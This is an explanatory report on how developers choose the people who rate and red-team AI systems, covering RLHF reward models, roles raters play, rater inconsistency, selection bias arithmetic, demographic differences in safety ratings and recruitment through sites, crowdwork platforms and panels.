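# Eligibility Rules for People Who Rate and Red-Team AI Systems

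## How people's ratings shape AI systems, and what the raters are asked for

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. In pre-training, developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing. A model with no further training tends to reproduce whatever is in that writing, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers therefore train it further, relying heavily on people's judgment. Some people read two answers to the same question and record which is better. Others try to get the model to give harmful answers, for example by explaining how to make a poison, and report whether they succeeded.

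A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's output a developer uses to train or evaluate the model. Research papers also call raters annotators or labelers. Many are crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform. Others are doctors, programmers or copywriters hired for their expertise, and some are users who click a thumbs-up. The AI company Anthropic uses workers from data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing and risks) for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses "AI trainers" in a similar role, according to Schwartz (2026), *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, which cites the news site 404 Media.

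An eligibility rule is any condition a person must meet to start or continue rating or red-teaming AI systems. Some rules are explicit, such as requiring a medical degree, while others are side effects of the task's design. The rater pool consists of the people who meet these rules and whose ratings the developer uses. Because training fits the model to the pool's judgments, the rules affect what the model treats as a good answer and which of its faults people find.

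### From a comparison to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two answers, A and B, to a prompt, such as a question about a sprained ankle, and a rater picks one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters usually answer on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers typically reduce this to a record of which answer won. The winner was only preferred to the other answer, and both may be wrong. A collection of these records is called preference data.

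The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict how raters would choose. The usual formula, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

`P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))`

A gap of zero gives A and B equal chances of winning. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives A a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70 raters in 100 preferred A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85 in A's favour. If the developer had admitted a different hundred people, of whom only 40 preferred A, the gap would be 0.41 in B's favour, and training would push the model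 towards B instead. A real reward model fits many prompts at once and will not match any single pair exactly, but the raters' choices still push it in the same direction. The score does not record the raters' reasons. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness and honesty among the qualities combined in that single number.

In the last step, the model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The reward model substitutes for the raters, who don't see most of these answers. The choices of a limited number of people therefore shape replies to questions that none of them read.

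Developers usually repeat this process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes it as continuing, with preference data and reward models changing from round to round. Lambert gives an example of a smaller purchase from a data vendor, which costs about $500,000 and arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't change who makes the comparisons.

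People also shape models by writing a constitution, a set of principles for training or steering a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model uses such principles to critique and compare outputs. Buyl and colleagues point out that the method draws one principle at a time instead of weighing them all together. Some people wrote the principles, and many more wrote the text from which the judging model learned what words like "harmful" mean. Anthropic's system card describes using both a constitution and human raters for the same models. Training aims at the values in the company's constitution, and crowdworkers also select preferences. Lambert notes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

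Some raters now write the grading criteria themselves. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows workers at Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people made up questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal.

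Red-teaming means deliberately probing a model for harmful or faulty behaviour so that developers can correct it. Red-teamers use their judgment to decide both what to try and whether the response was a failure. A fault that no red-teamer thinks to look for will probably stay in the model.

### Where eligibility rules enter

One of the Mercor workers, who goes by Katya in the article, was an unemployed content marketer. She saw an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour, did an on-camera interview with an AI interviewer, signed a contract, and agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped two days after she started. The next offer scheduled the induction call for 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing. Being available at such short notice was, in effect, another eligibility rule.

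Such rules enter at six points:

- Recruitment: where the developer or its vendor looks for people, and who hears of the work.
- Pay: what the work pays, and how steadily, which decides who can afford to do it.
- Tests, which applicants must pass before their ratings count.
- Credentials, such as a degree, a professional licence or years in a job.
- Identity checks, meant to establish that each rater is a real person and a separate one.
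- Track record: a rater's past ratings decide whether that person continues.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, report that the field tends to judge raters' suitability by their past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters, whatever the task. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF with survey research and content moderation, and identify choosing raters and instructing them as two stages that strongly affect the values in the resulting model. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards even on the basic step of defining the population.

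### What the ratings are for

A developer that wants to test applicants needs an answer key, which company staff or specialists could write. For some questions, there may be no key to write. The developer must first decide what the ratings are for, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers mostly leave that unsaid. Coyne distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority.

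On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with. They should therefore admit the people whose answers best predict their own and drop raters whose answers drift from theirs. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train a model with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for applicants.

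On the evidence model, ratings give the designers reason to believe something they did not already know. If that something is a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, raters need to know the subject. The case for asking several of them rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a majority is right more often than any one of them. When each is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 percent. But when raters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If unqualified raters are each right only 40 percent of the time on a hard factual question, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 25 percent. Independence is also a strong assumption, because raters who share a misconception make the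 same mistakes.

Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Individual raters then need no qualifications, but the pool has to resemble the community. A developer could instead look for the few people who judge the community's views unusually well, though it would be hard to identify them without polling everyone else. If 30 percent of the community object to the phrase, the ratings should show that percentage. They won't if a test removes raters for disagreeing or if a majority vote reduces the result to "not offensive".

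On the authority model, ratings give designers a binding reason to act because of who the raters are, much as a fair vote gives the losing side reason to accept the result. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has this authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by it.

| Role of the ratings | Whom to admit | How to check them | What disagreement means | A question in keeping with the role |
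|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who predict the designers' answers | Against the designers' own answers | Error, or unclear instructions | "Which best fits company policy?" |
| Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | By agreement among qualified raters | Somebody is wrong | Is this true, given what you know? |
| Evidence of a community's views | A sample that resembles the community | By checking the sample and the raters' understanding of the task | The spread of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? |
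| Authority | A random, representative sample | By checking the sample and the raters' understanding of the task | A dispute to settle fairly | Should the system be able to produce this? |

Some of these roles can be combined. If designers only want the facts, they can extend their judgment by hiring people who know the facts, so the same raters provide both extension and evidence. A jury combines evidence and authority, since its verdict has force both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen by chance. Extension and authority can't be combined, because a sample of the public has standing through its independence from the designers, and selecting its members for agreement with the designers removes that independence.

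Real projects don't fit Coyne's categories so neatly. The InstructGPT researchers also had applicants rate their own ability to spot speech that different groups would find sensitive, which suggests a search for knowledge the designers lacked. They told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose sense of those words to use. In a 2022 Anthropic project, by contrast, researchers did not filter crowdworkers on agreement, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classifies this project under evidence, but it fits only loosely. The researchers said their aim was to evaluate a training technique, and almost any coherent set of ratings might have served that purpose.

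Confusion about what raters are asked for can muddle the data and also obscure who is responsible for the result. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that raters' judgments become the "human preferences" of alignment, while project managers or clients often choose which values take priority. If a company advertises the judgment of the public but quietly keeps only the raters who agree with its staff, it appears to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

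### A medical answer, a crude joke and a political essay

The evidence model fits the first example, an answer about how much paracetamol a feverish child can have. The developer admits pharmacists and paediatric nurses as raters, and if they split six to four, it checks who is right. Under the extension model, the entry test would pass an applicant who repeats a mistake the designers made about the dose and fail a pharmacist who corrects it. Under the authority model, a representative sample would vote on the dose, which nobody would want.

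But the dose is only part of a medical answer. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One candidate reply raises the possibility of a brain tumour, another kindly refers the user to a doctor, and another says they are surely healthy. A rater's preference depends on whether they put accuracy, referral to an expert or reassurance first, and they can defend any of the three as a principle. A pharmacist's licence doesn't settle that ranking, although clinicians may know more than most people about what frightens patients. A credential rule that covers the whole answer lets specialists decide its caution and tone as well as the dose. Coyne advises splitting such a task and running a separate process for each part.

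There is no fact of that kind about the crude joke. If the joke is a matter of the product's style, Coyne thinks the company may decide as it likes, because it has something like a property right in how its model talks. If the question is whether people find the joke offensive, the developer needs a sample. Suppose the joke is about a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. A representative sample of 200 raters contains ten of its members. If nine of the ten take offence, and so do 19 of the other 190, the total is 28, or 14 percent. A majority vote records the joke as harmless. Keeping the percentage is better, but it still hides the fact that nearly all the raters from that group objected. For questions about who gets hurt, Coyne therefore puts diversity in the pool ahead of strict proportion, which in practice means admitting more members of small groups than their share of the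 population would justify. On the authority model, the same 200 people would decide whether the system should be able to tell the joke at all, and the developer would be obliged to follow their decision, perhaps with some protection for the minority.

People who know the subject can judge the factual claims in a political essay, such as one arguing for the abolition of inheritance tax, but their expertise doesn't settle whether the model should argue one side or what caveats it should add. Extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment, would carry the politics of a few employees to every user, so Coyne prefers authority, in which a representative body decides. Coyne takes the same view of whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, while granting that the question of who won has an objective answer. This is harder to accept, because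 a representative sample could vote for silence about something true. Coyne's reason is that refusing to answer raises its own question of democratic legitimacy. Someone also has to decide how much each part of an answer counts towards the final score, and Coyne says only that this, too, could be left to the designers, based on evidence or decided by a representative body.

### Whether ratings express preferences at all

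Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings often don't carry a judgment, although every one of these roles assumes they do. Their argument starts from survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion and replies anyway. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, or misread the task. Only the remaining answers express genuine preferences.

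The evidence comes from two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which some raters scored the same or very similar items more than once. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater scored one phrasing of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and another at 0. Across 281 ratings of PluriHarms prompt pairs with the same meaning, 29 percent differed by more than 15 points on the hundred-point scale and 17 percent by more than 30. The paper also gives a higher figure, 36 percent of all similar pairs in that dataset, but more than half of those comparisons involved prompts that differ in harm.

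Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which PRISM raters contradicted themselves on identical text, and judged 57 percent of them to be non-attitudes. That figure covers only the contradictions, so it is weak evidence about ratings in general. They also distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by content, so it is unsurprising that trivial greetings were classified as non-attitudes.

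The most important finding for eligibility is that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this could be an artifact of the scale, since raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Still, errors in the same direction don't cancel out when a developer adds more raters. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it with a questionnaire and would have to ask people the same thing twice.

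Working conditions can also lead raters recruited for their independent judgment to reproduce the designers' views, though nobody decided that they should. Munir and colleagues describe crowdworkers who suppress their own view and guess at the requester's, because they may not be paid if they deviate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add that a choice may reflect the rater's state at the time, such as prolonged distress, as well as the two answers on the screen.

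The answer to the objection that raters lack stable preferences depends on their role. The objection is weakest when raters extend the designers' judgment, because that role doesn't require preferences of their own. A rater who contradicts herself predicts the designers' judgments poorly, and they can detect this by checking her ratings against their answer key. When ratings are used as evidence of a fact, they need to be accurate, and inconsistent raters can achieve that collectively so long as the same wording doesn't mislead them all at once. The objection is strongest when ratings are used as evidence of a community's views, since there may be no settled view to measure. It is less clear how much the objection matters when raters have the authority to decide. Jurors often have no opinion before the trial, and nobody thinks less of the verdict for that, but they hear the case and argue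 about it first, unlike a rater who reacts in seconds to a turn of phrase.

The datasets may also make raters look less consistent than ordinary training data would, because they record scores, and a person can easily forget what a 50 meant last week. Choosing between two answers on the screen is easier, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that raters probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They also grant that a rater who picks A in 75 percent of settings has a weak preference worth training on. These data don't show how often raters reverse a direct choice. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option and then give the other a higher score, so the two methods aren't simply interchangeable.

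Two inexpensive remedies are to repeat a small set of items, some of them reworded, and to let raters say they have no preference, which the eight-point scale does not allow. But dropping the people who fail the repeats would move the pool's verdicts towards "harmful" on the PluriHarms data, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce a better reward model. Under the extension model, the designers can check whether they agree with the flipped verdicts, but under the authority model they would be taking away people's votes for changing their minds.

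## How much the choice of raters changes the ratings and the trained model

Removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data changed verdicts because those raters also tended to see less harm. Any eligibility rule has a similar effect if the people it excludes think differently from those it admits. Selection bias is the gap between participants' views and those of the population they are meant to represent.

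### The arithmetic of a skewed pool

Give each person in the population two numbers. One is their opinion, y, which is 1 if they object to an output and 0 if they don't. The other is p, their probability of joining the pool, which depends on everything from whether they see the advertisement to whether they pass the test. People with a high p turn up more often, so the average opinion among participants is mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtracting the population's average opinion gives:

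`participants' mean - population mean = covariance(p, y) / mean(p)`

The covariance is mean(p × y) minus mean(p) × mean(y). It is negative when objectors are less likely to join than other people, positive when they are more likely, and zero when joining is unrelated to opinion.

Suppose 20 percent of people object to an output, and they join the rater pool at a rate of 5 percent while everyone else joins at 15 percent. Let p be a person's probability of joining, and let y be 1 if the person objects and 0 otherwise. The mean of p is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.13, and the mean of p × y is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the covariance is 0.01 - 0.13 × 0.2 = -0.016. Dividing the covariance by the mean of p gives -0.123, so the share of objectors in the pool is 12.3 percentage points lower than in the population, or 7.7 percent instead of 20 percent.

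Inviting more people doesn't help, because the number of raters doesn't appear in the formula. If the developer invites 10,000 people, it gets 1,300 raters, and 100 of them, or 7.7 percent, object. If it invites 100,000, it gets 13,000 raters and 1,000 objectors, which is the same share. Doubling everyone's chance of joining, perhaps by raising pay, doesn't help either, because the covariance and the mean both double. A low response rate does no harm by itself. If 1 percent of people joined regardless of their opinion, the pool would match the population apart from chance differences.

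The skew grows when developers combine ratings by majority vote. With three raters per item, the chance that at least two object falls from 10.4 percent in a representative pool to 1.7 percent in the skewed pool. If the objectors prefer another answer and everyone else prefers the one they object to, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' reward scores rises from 1.39 to 2.48. Reweighting can correct the skew, but only if the developer knows how likely different people were to join the pool.

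### How differently groups rate

The size of the bias also depends on how much people's ratings differ. Google researchers built a public dataset, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), to measure those differences. People tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and raters judged its last reply. Most such projects use three to five raters per item. In the part that *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes in most detail, 123 Americans, recruited for balance by race and age, each rated the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". A different pool of 173 people in the US and India rated another 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

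The researchers then dropped 19 of the 123 raters, 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, for poor work such as rushing or giving every conversation the same rating. The men may have been less careful, but removing raters for poor work also changed the gender balance. On 34 percent of the conversations, most of the remaining 104 raters disagreed with the experts' label.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this set. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36 percent called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. In all, 61 of the 104 raters called it unsafe, which implies a rate of 64 percent among those who were neither White nor Black, much closer to the Black raters' rate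 than to the White raters'.

In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) express a population's view as the average of its groups' views, weighted by group size. Under this formula, a recruitment rule could change the majority verdict on this reply by changing the racial makeup of the pool. In a pool of only Black and White raters, a majority would call the reply unsafe if more than about 41 percent of the raters were Black. If 30 percent were Black, 46 percent of the pool would call it unsafe.

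The groups are small, so the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations some gaps this large would appear by chance. This one is more believable than most because the history of violence against Black Americans is an obvious reason for it.

Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings by 252 raters. These models give each rater a baseline for strictness and each conversation a baseline for severity, then estimate the effects of traits such as race and gender. With the other traits held constant, race alone had no clear effect, but some combinations of traits did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely to. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe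 rose by 33 points, from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. There were only ten Indigenous raters, so this result needs repeating.

The baselines alone accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation in ratings, and adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent. This increase understates the effect of background because the baselines already included most of it. A rater who is strict partly because of her background has a strict baseline. A more informative measure is how much of the difference between baselines demographics account for. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measured this for eight safety datasets and found an average of 5.25 percent, with 7.4 percent for the larger DICES set. Grouping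 raters' countries by the values their populations report in the World Values Survey accounted for about as much, and in six of the eight datasets it improved predictions beyond what demographics could do.

Most of the difference in strictness lies between people whose recorded demographics are the same. But two groups can be equally strict overall and object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their values are traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items were ones that exactly one group would probably judge unsafe. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found a comment abusing the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. A pool without the objecting group would pass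 such items as safe. The 10 percent figure is rough because a group needed only three ratings on an item to count, and a stricter threshold reduced it to about 3 percent.

Some disagreement between raters is noise. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 40 people rate each of the 990 conversations and found that about a quarter of the conversations split them almost evenly. A three-person panel's verdict on these would be close to a coin toss, whatever the raters' demographics. When 19 of the same raters repeated the exercise four months later, eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions may be few, since each conversation came with 25 questions, but one rater had 3,199.

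There is also evidence against large group differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in a range of scenarios, and their tendency to favour a given trait was consistent across all the recorded demographic groups. This is an overall rate, so it could hide opposite differences on particular scenarios. Researchers also disagree about whether demographics help to predict ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model given raters' demographic groups did no better than one given shuffled groups, but it reaches a different conclusion from the same data. The answer therefore seems to depend partly on how the model uses the demographic information.

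### From ratings to a trained model

Different ratings need not produce noticeably different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a small model without safety training.

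Men's odds of calling a reply toxic were 18 percent lower than women's. If half of women called a reply toxic, about 45 percent of men would, a smaller difference than the reported "18% less toxic" suggests. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 percent higher than White participants', roughly the difference between 50 and 59 percent. Conservatives also rated emotional awareness higher than liberals did. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

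The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) seven small models on feedback from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from each group. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results from 0 to 1. The table gives the pooled differences for the three group comparisons. The other rows come from subtracting one pooled effect from another.

| What changed in the training data | Score | Difference |
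|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point instead of two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| Average rating instead of majority vote | Toxicity | 0.071 lower |
| All ratings instead of majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |
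| All ratings instead of unanimous items only | Toxicity | 0.203 lower |

GPT-4o-mini scored each reply 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more replies in a hundred counted as emotionally aware. The groups who gave higher ratings for emotional awareness produced models that scored lower on it, likely because raters who already find the replies considerate give the model less to correct.

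The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with it about 85 percent of the time, but this doesn't establish whose idea of emotional awareness the scores reflect. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might suit Black users better and still score lower. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of raters changed the models, but it provides little evidence about which group's feedback made them better.

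### Why the handling of disagreement mattered more

Men and women both disagree among themselves about ratings. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many labels would therefore be much the same whichever group supplied them. A rule for settling disagreements, however, applies whenever raters disagree, which they did in 85 percent of cases.

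Majority voting worked especially badly here because each item had only 3.1 raters on average and the scale had five points. When two raters disagree, or three give three different answers, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This probably explains why majority voting reduced toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than the 0.146 from keeping a single rater's answer. Even when there is a majority, voting ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. If three people rate a reply's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5, the majority vote is 2 and the average is 3.

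Keeping every rating helps partly because it provides more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 items, and requiring unanimity would leave roughly 260 of those items. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per item and still reduced toxicity by 0.229, close to the 0.242 from using all the ratings.

The scale probably matters for similar reasons. Training used pairs in which one reply had a higher rating than the other. On a five-point scale, a mildly rude reply can get a higher rating than a vicious one, but on a two-point scale both may count as toxic, so the pair can't be used. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

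These results come from a narrow setting. Men and women can be expected to disagree about prompts on gender, so the gender effect may be smaller on ordinary requests, while other divisions may matter more on other subjects. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and lacked the usual safety training, which left plenty of toxicity to reduce. Developers of large commercial models combine rater feedback with much other training, so changing the raters could have a quite different effect there. Ali and colleagues also removed about a quarter of their recruits for inattention, answering too quickly or suspicious response patterns. Of those who remained, 54 percent leaned liberal and 19 percent leaned conservative.

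The comparisons also replace every man with a woman, which few eligibility rules would do. If the effect is proportional to women's share of the pool, a rule that raised that share from 50 to 60 percent would lower the toxicity score by only 0.0035.

But an eligibility rule can select people by opinion, as when objectors decline to join or applicants must agree with the company's staff. The resulting groups differ in opinion far more than men and women do. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports an experiment closer to this case, in which researchers trained two small models on either left-wing or right-wing positions. On most policy issues the models moved in the intended direction, with few differences between languages. Both had leaned left beforehand, and right-wing data moved them further than left-wing data did. The researchers did not recruit raters,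 but the experiment suggests that training on one side's opinions can have a clear effect even where changing the raters' demographics has a small one.

### Whose opinions finished models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared finished models' answers to 1,498 questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. The questions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Training on human feedback shifted the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

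*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models from that time also resembled the demographic groups that had supplied their ratings. We would expect this if models take on their raters' views. But the developers also chose the prompts and wrote the instructions, and comparing finished models can't separate these influences. The models are now several generations old.

Later research gives more support to the finding that models lean left than to the idea that human feedback makes them resemble one particular demographic group. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, several studies have found left-leaning answers, but a 2024 study found too little evidence that models hold a consistent ideology across subjects. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models adapted strongly when users stated their political preferences, while users' race, gender, age and education had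 small and uneven effects. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) matched small models to raters in a content moderation dataset and found that different models resembled different groups. One Llama model came closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and one Qwen model to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures.

### Demographics as a stand-in for values

DICES explicitly uses demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are most defensible for defining a population and checking who is in it, and less so for assuming that a group has one viewpoint. They also show that a model can predict the overall result correctly while being wrong about each group. If two equally large groups choose answer A 80 percent and 20 percent of the time, a model that predicts 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second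 still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right.

A demographic quota can fail in a similar way. Suppose that in the earlier population, where 20 percent object, the objectors are 25 percent of women and 15 percent of men. In both groups, objectors join at 5 percent and everyone else at 15 percent. Objectors then make up 10 percent of the women who join and 5.6 percent of the men. If the developer fills exactly half the pool with women, objectors are 7.8 percent of it, compared with 7.7 percent without the quota. The quota balances the pool by sex but barely moves the share of objectors towards the true 20 percent, because the rule screens out objectors of both sexes.

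Quotas help more when the rule has excluded most of a group whose members object to things that others overlook, as with the comment about the Catholic Church. If the rule selects people by opinion within each group, quotas can't correct for it, and the developer needs to know something about applicants' values. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which moral values and individual rating behaviour predicted safety ratings better than demographics did, but they note that this information is costly and hard to collect at scale. Applicants who need the work may also try to guess which values will get them in.

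## Recruiting and paying raters

A developer can fill a quota only with people it can reach. The places it recruits from and the terms it offers exclude many people before it tests anyone or asks for a credential.

| Source | Who can be reached | Who tends to join | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and website visitors | People who already use the product or know the site | Enthusiasts and frequent users | People who avoid AI or have no spare time |
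| Crowdworkers | Account holders in countries that the platform and the client accept | People who find the pay worthwhile and are online when the task appears | People who earn more elsewhere, or lack the required language or device |
| Survey panels | People on the panel company's list | Members who answer invitations | People who never join panels |
| Contracted staff | Applicants whom a vendor can check and pay | People who need the income and can work irregular hours | People who can't start at short notice or won't accept monitoring |

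### Unpaid users and visitors

The best-documented volunteers are the visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and can vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. In return, visitors get free access to the models and learn the models' names after voting. Anyone can take part, and LMArena describes its community as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

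Even when anyone can rate, the people who do are self-selected. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data reflect two decisions, to use the site and to vote. The effects of these decisions multiply. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population, and its members are half as likely as other people to visit the site and, once there, half as likely to vote. They vote at a quarter of the rate of everyone else, so they make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or 5.9 percent, of voters. A thumbs-up button inside a product reaches even fewer people, because those who dislike the product enough to leave also stop rating it.

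A few volunteers also cast a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The most active 1 percent of voters cast 22 percent of the votes, about 70 each, while the rest averaged 2.5. These figures are approximate because the site identifies voters by network address, which a whole office may share. On *3D Arena* (2025), a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, most users cast ten votes or fewer, but the 3.7 percent who cast more than 50 supplied at least 12 percent of the total.

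Votes also depend on when people cast them. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of unchanged models and found that the share marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 percent over the whole period. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so changes in who voted can't explain the whole rise. Later newcomers also started with higher standards than earlier ones. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts made little difference, but the data contain no prompt text, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways the controls missed.

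Yet voters who did choose an answer picked the stronger model at the same rate throughout 2024. Developers can therefore combine votes from different months more safely when they ask volunteers which answer is better than when they ask whether an answer is acceptable. If they ask about acceptability, they can include the same pairs every month and subtract the drift in those pairs' results. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs, this correction cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

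### Crowdworkers, panels and contracted staff

Paid platforms find people much faster than unpaid recruiting does. *EYEORG* (2019), a study of how quickly web pages seem to load, recruited 100 paid participants on the platform CrowdFlower in about an hour, for $12 in total. Finding 100 unpaid friends and colleagues by email and social media took ten days. The paid group came from 30 countries, most commonly Venezuela, and the unpaid group came from 12, most commonly the US. Both groups were about three quarters male.

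A task that fills within an hour goes to people who are online at the time, which favours some time zones and people without a fixed day job. Many of the raters may also come from a single country. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), a third of the 555 contributors from one crowdwork platform were in Venezuela.

Clients can filter the pool of raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited crowdworkers to label interview quotes about vaccination, and admitted only those in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language, had attended college, and had approval ratings of at least 95 percent. These filters exclude someone in Nigeria who grew up speaking English and a British plumber who left school at 16, whose views on vaccination may differ from those of the people admitted. People who only have a phone are probably excluded from some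 rating work too, since it is hard to compare two long answers on a small screen.

A survey panel gives the developer more control, because the panel company knows its members' backgrounds and can invite people to match a census. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and participants read the questions in local languages.

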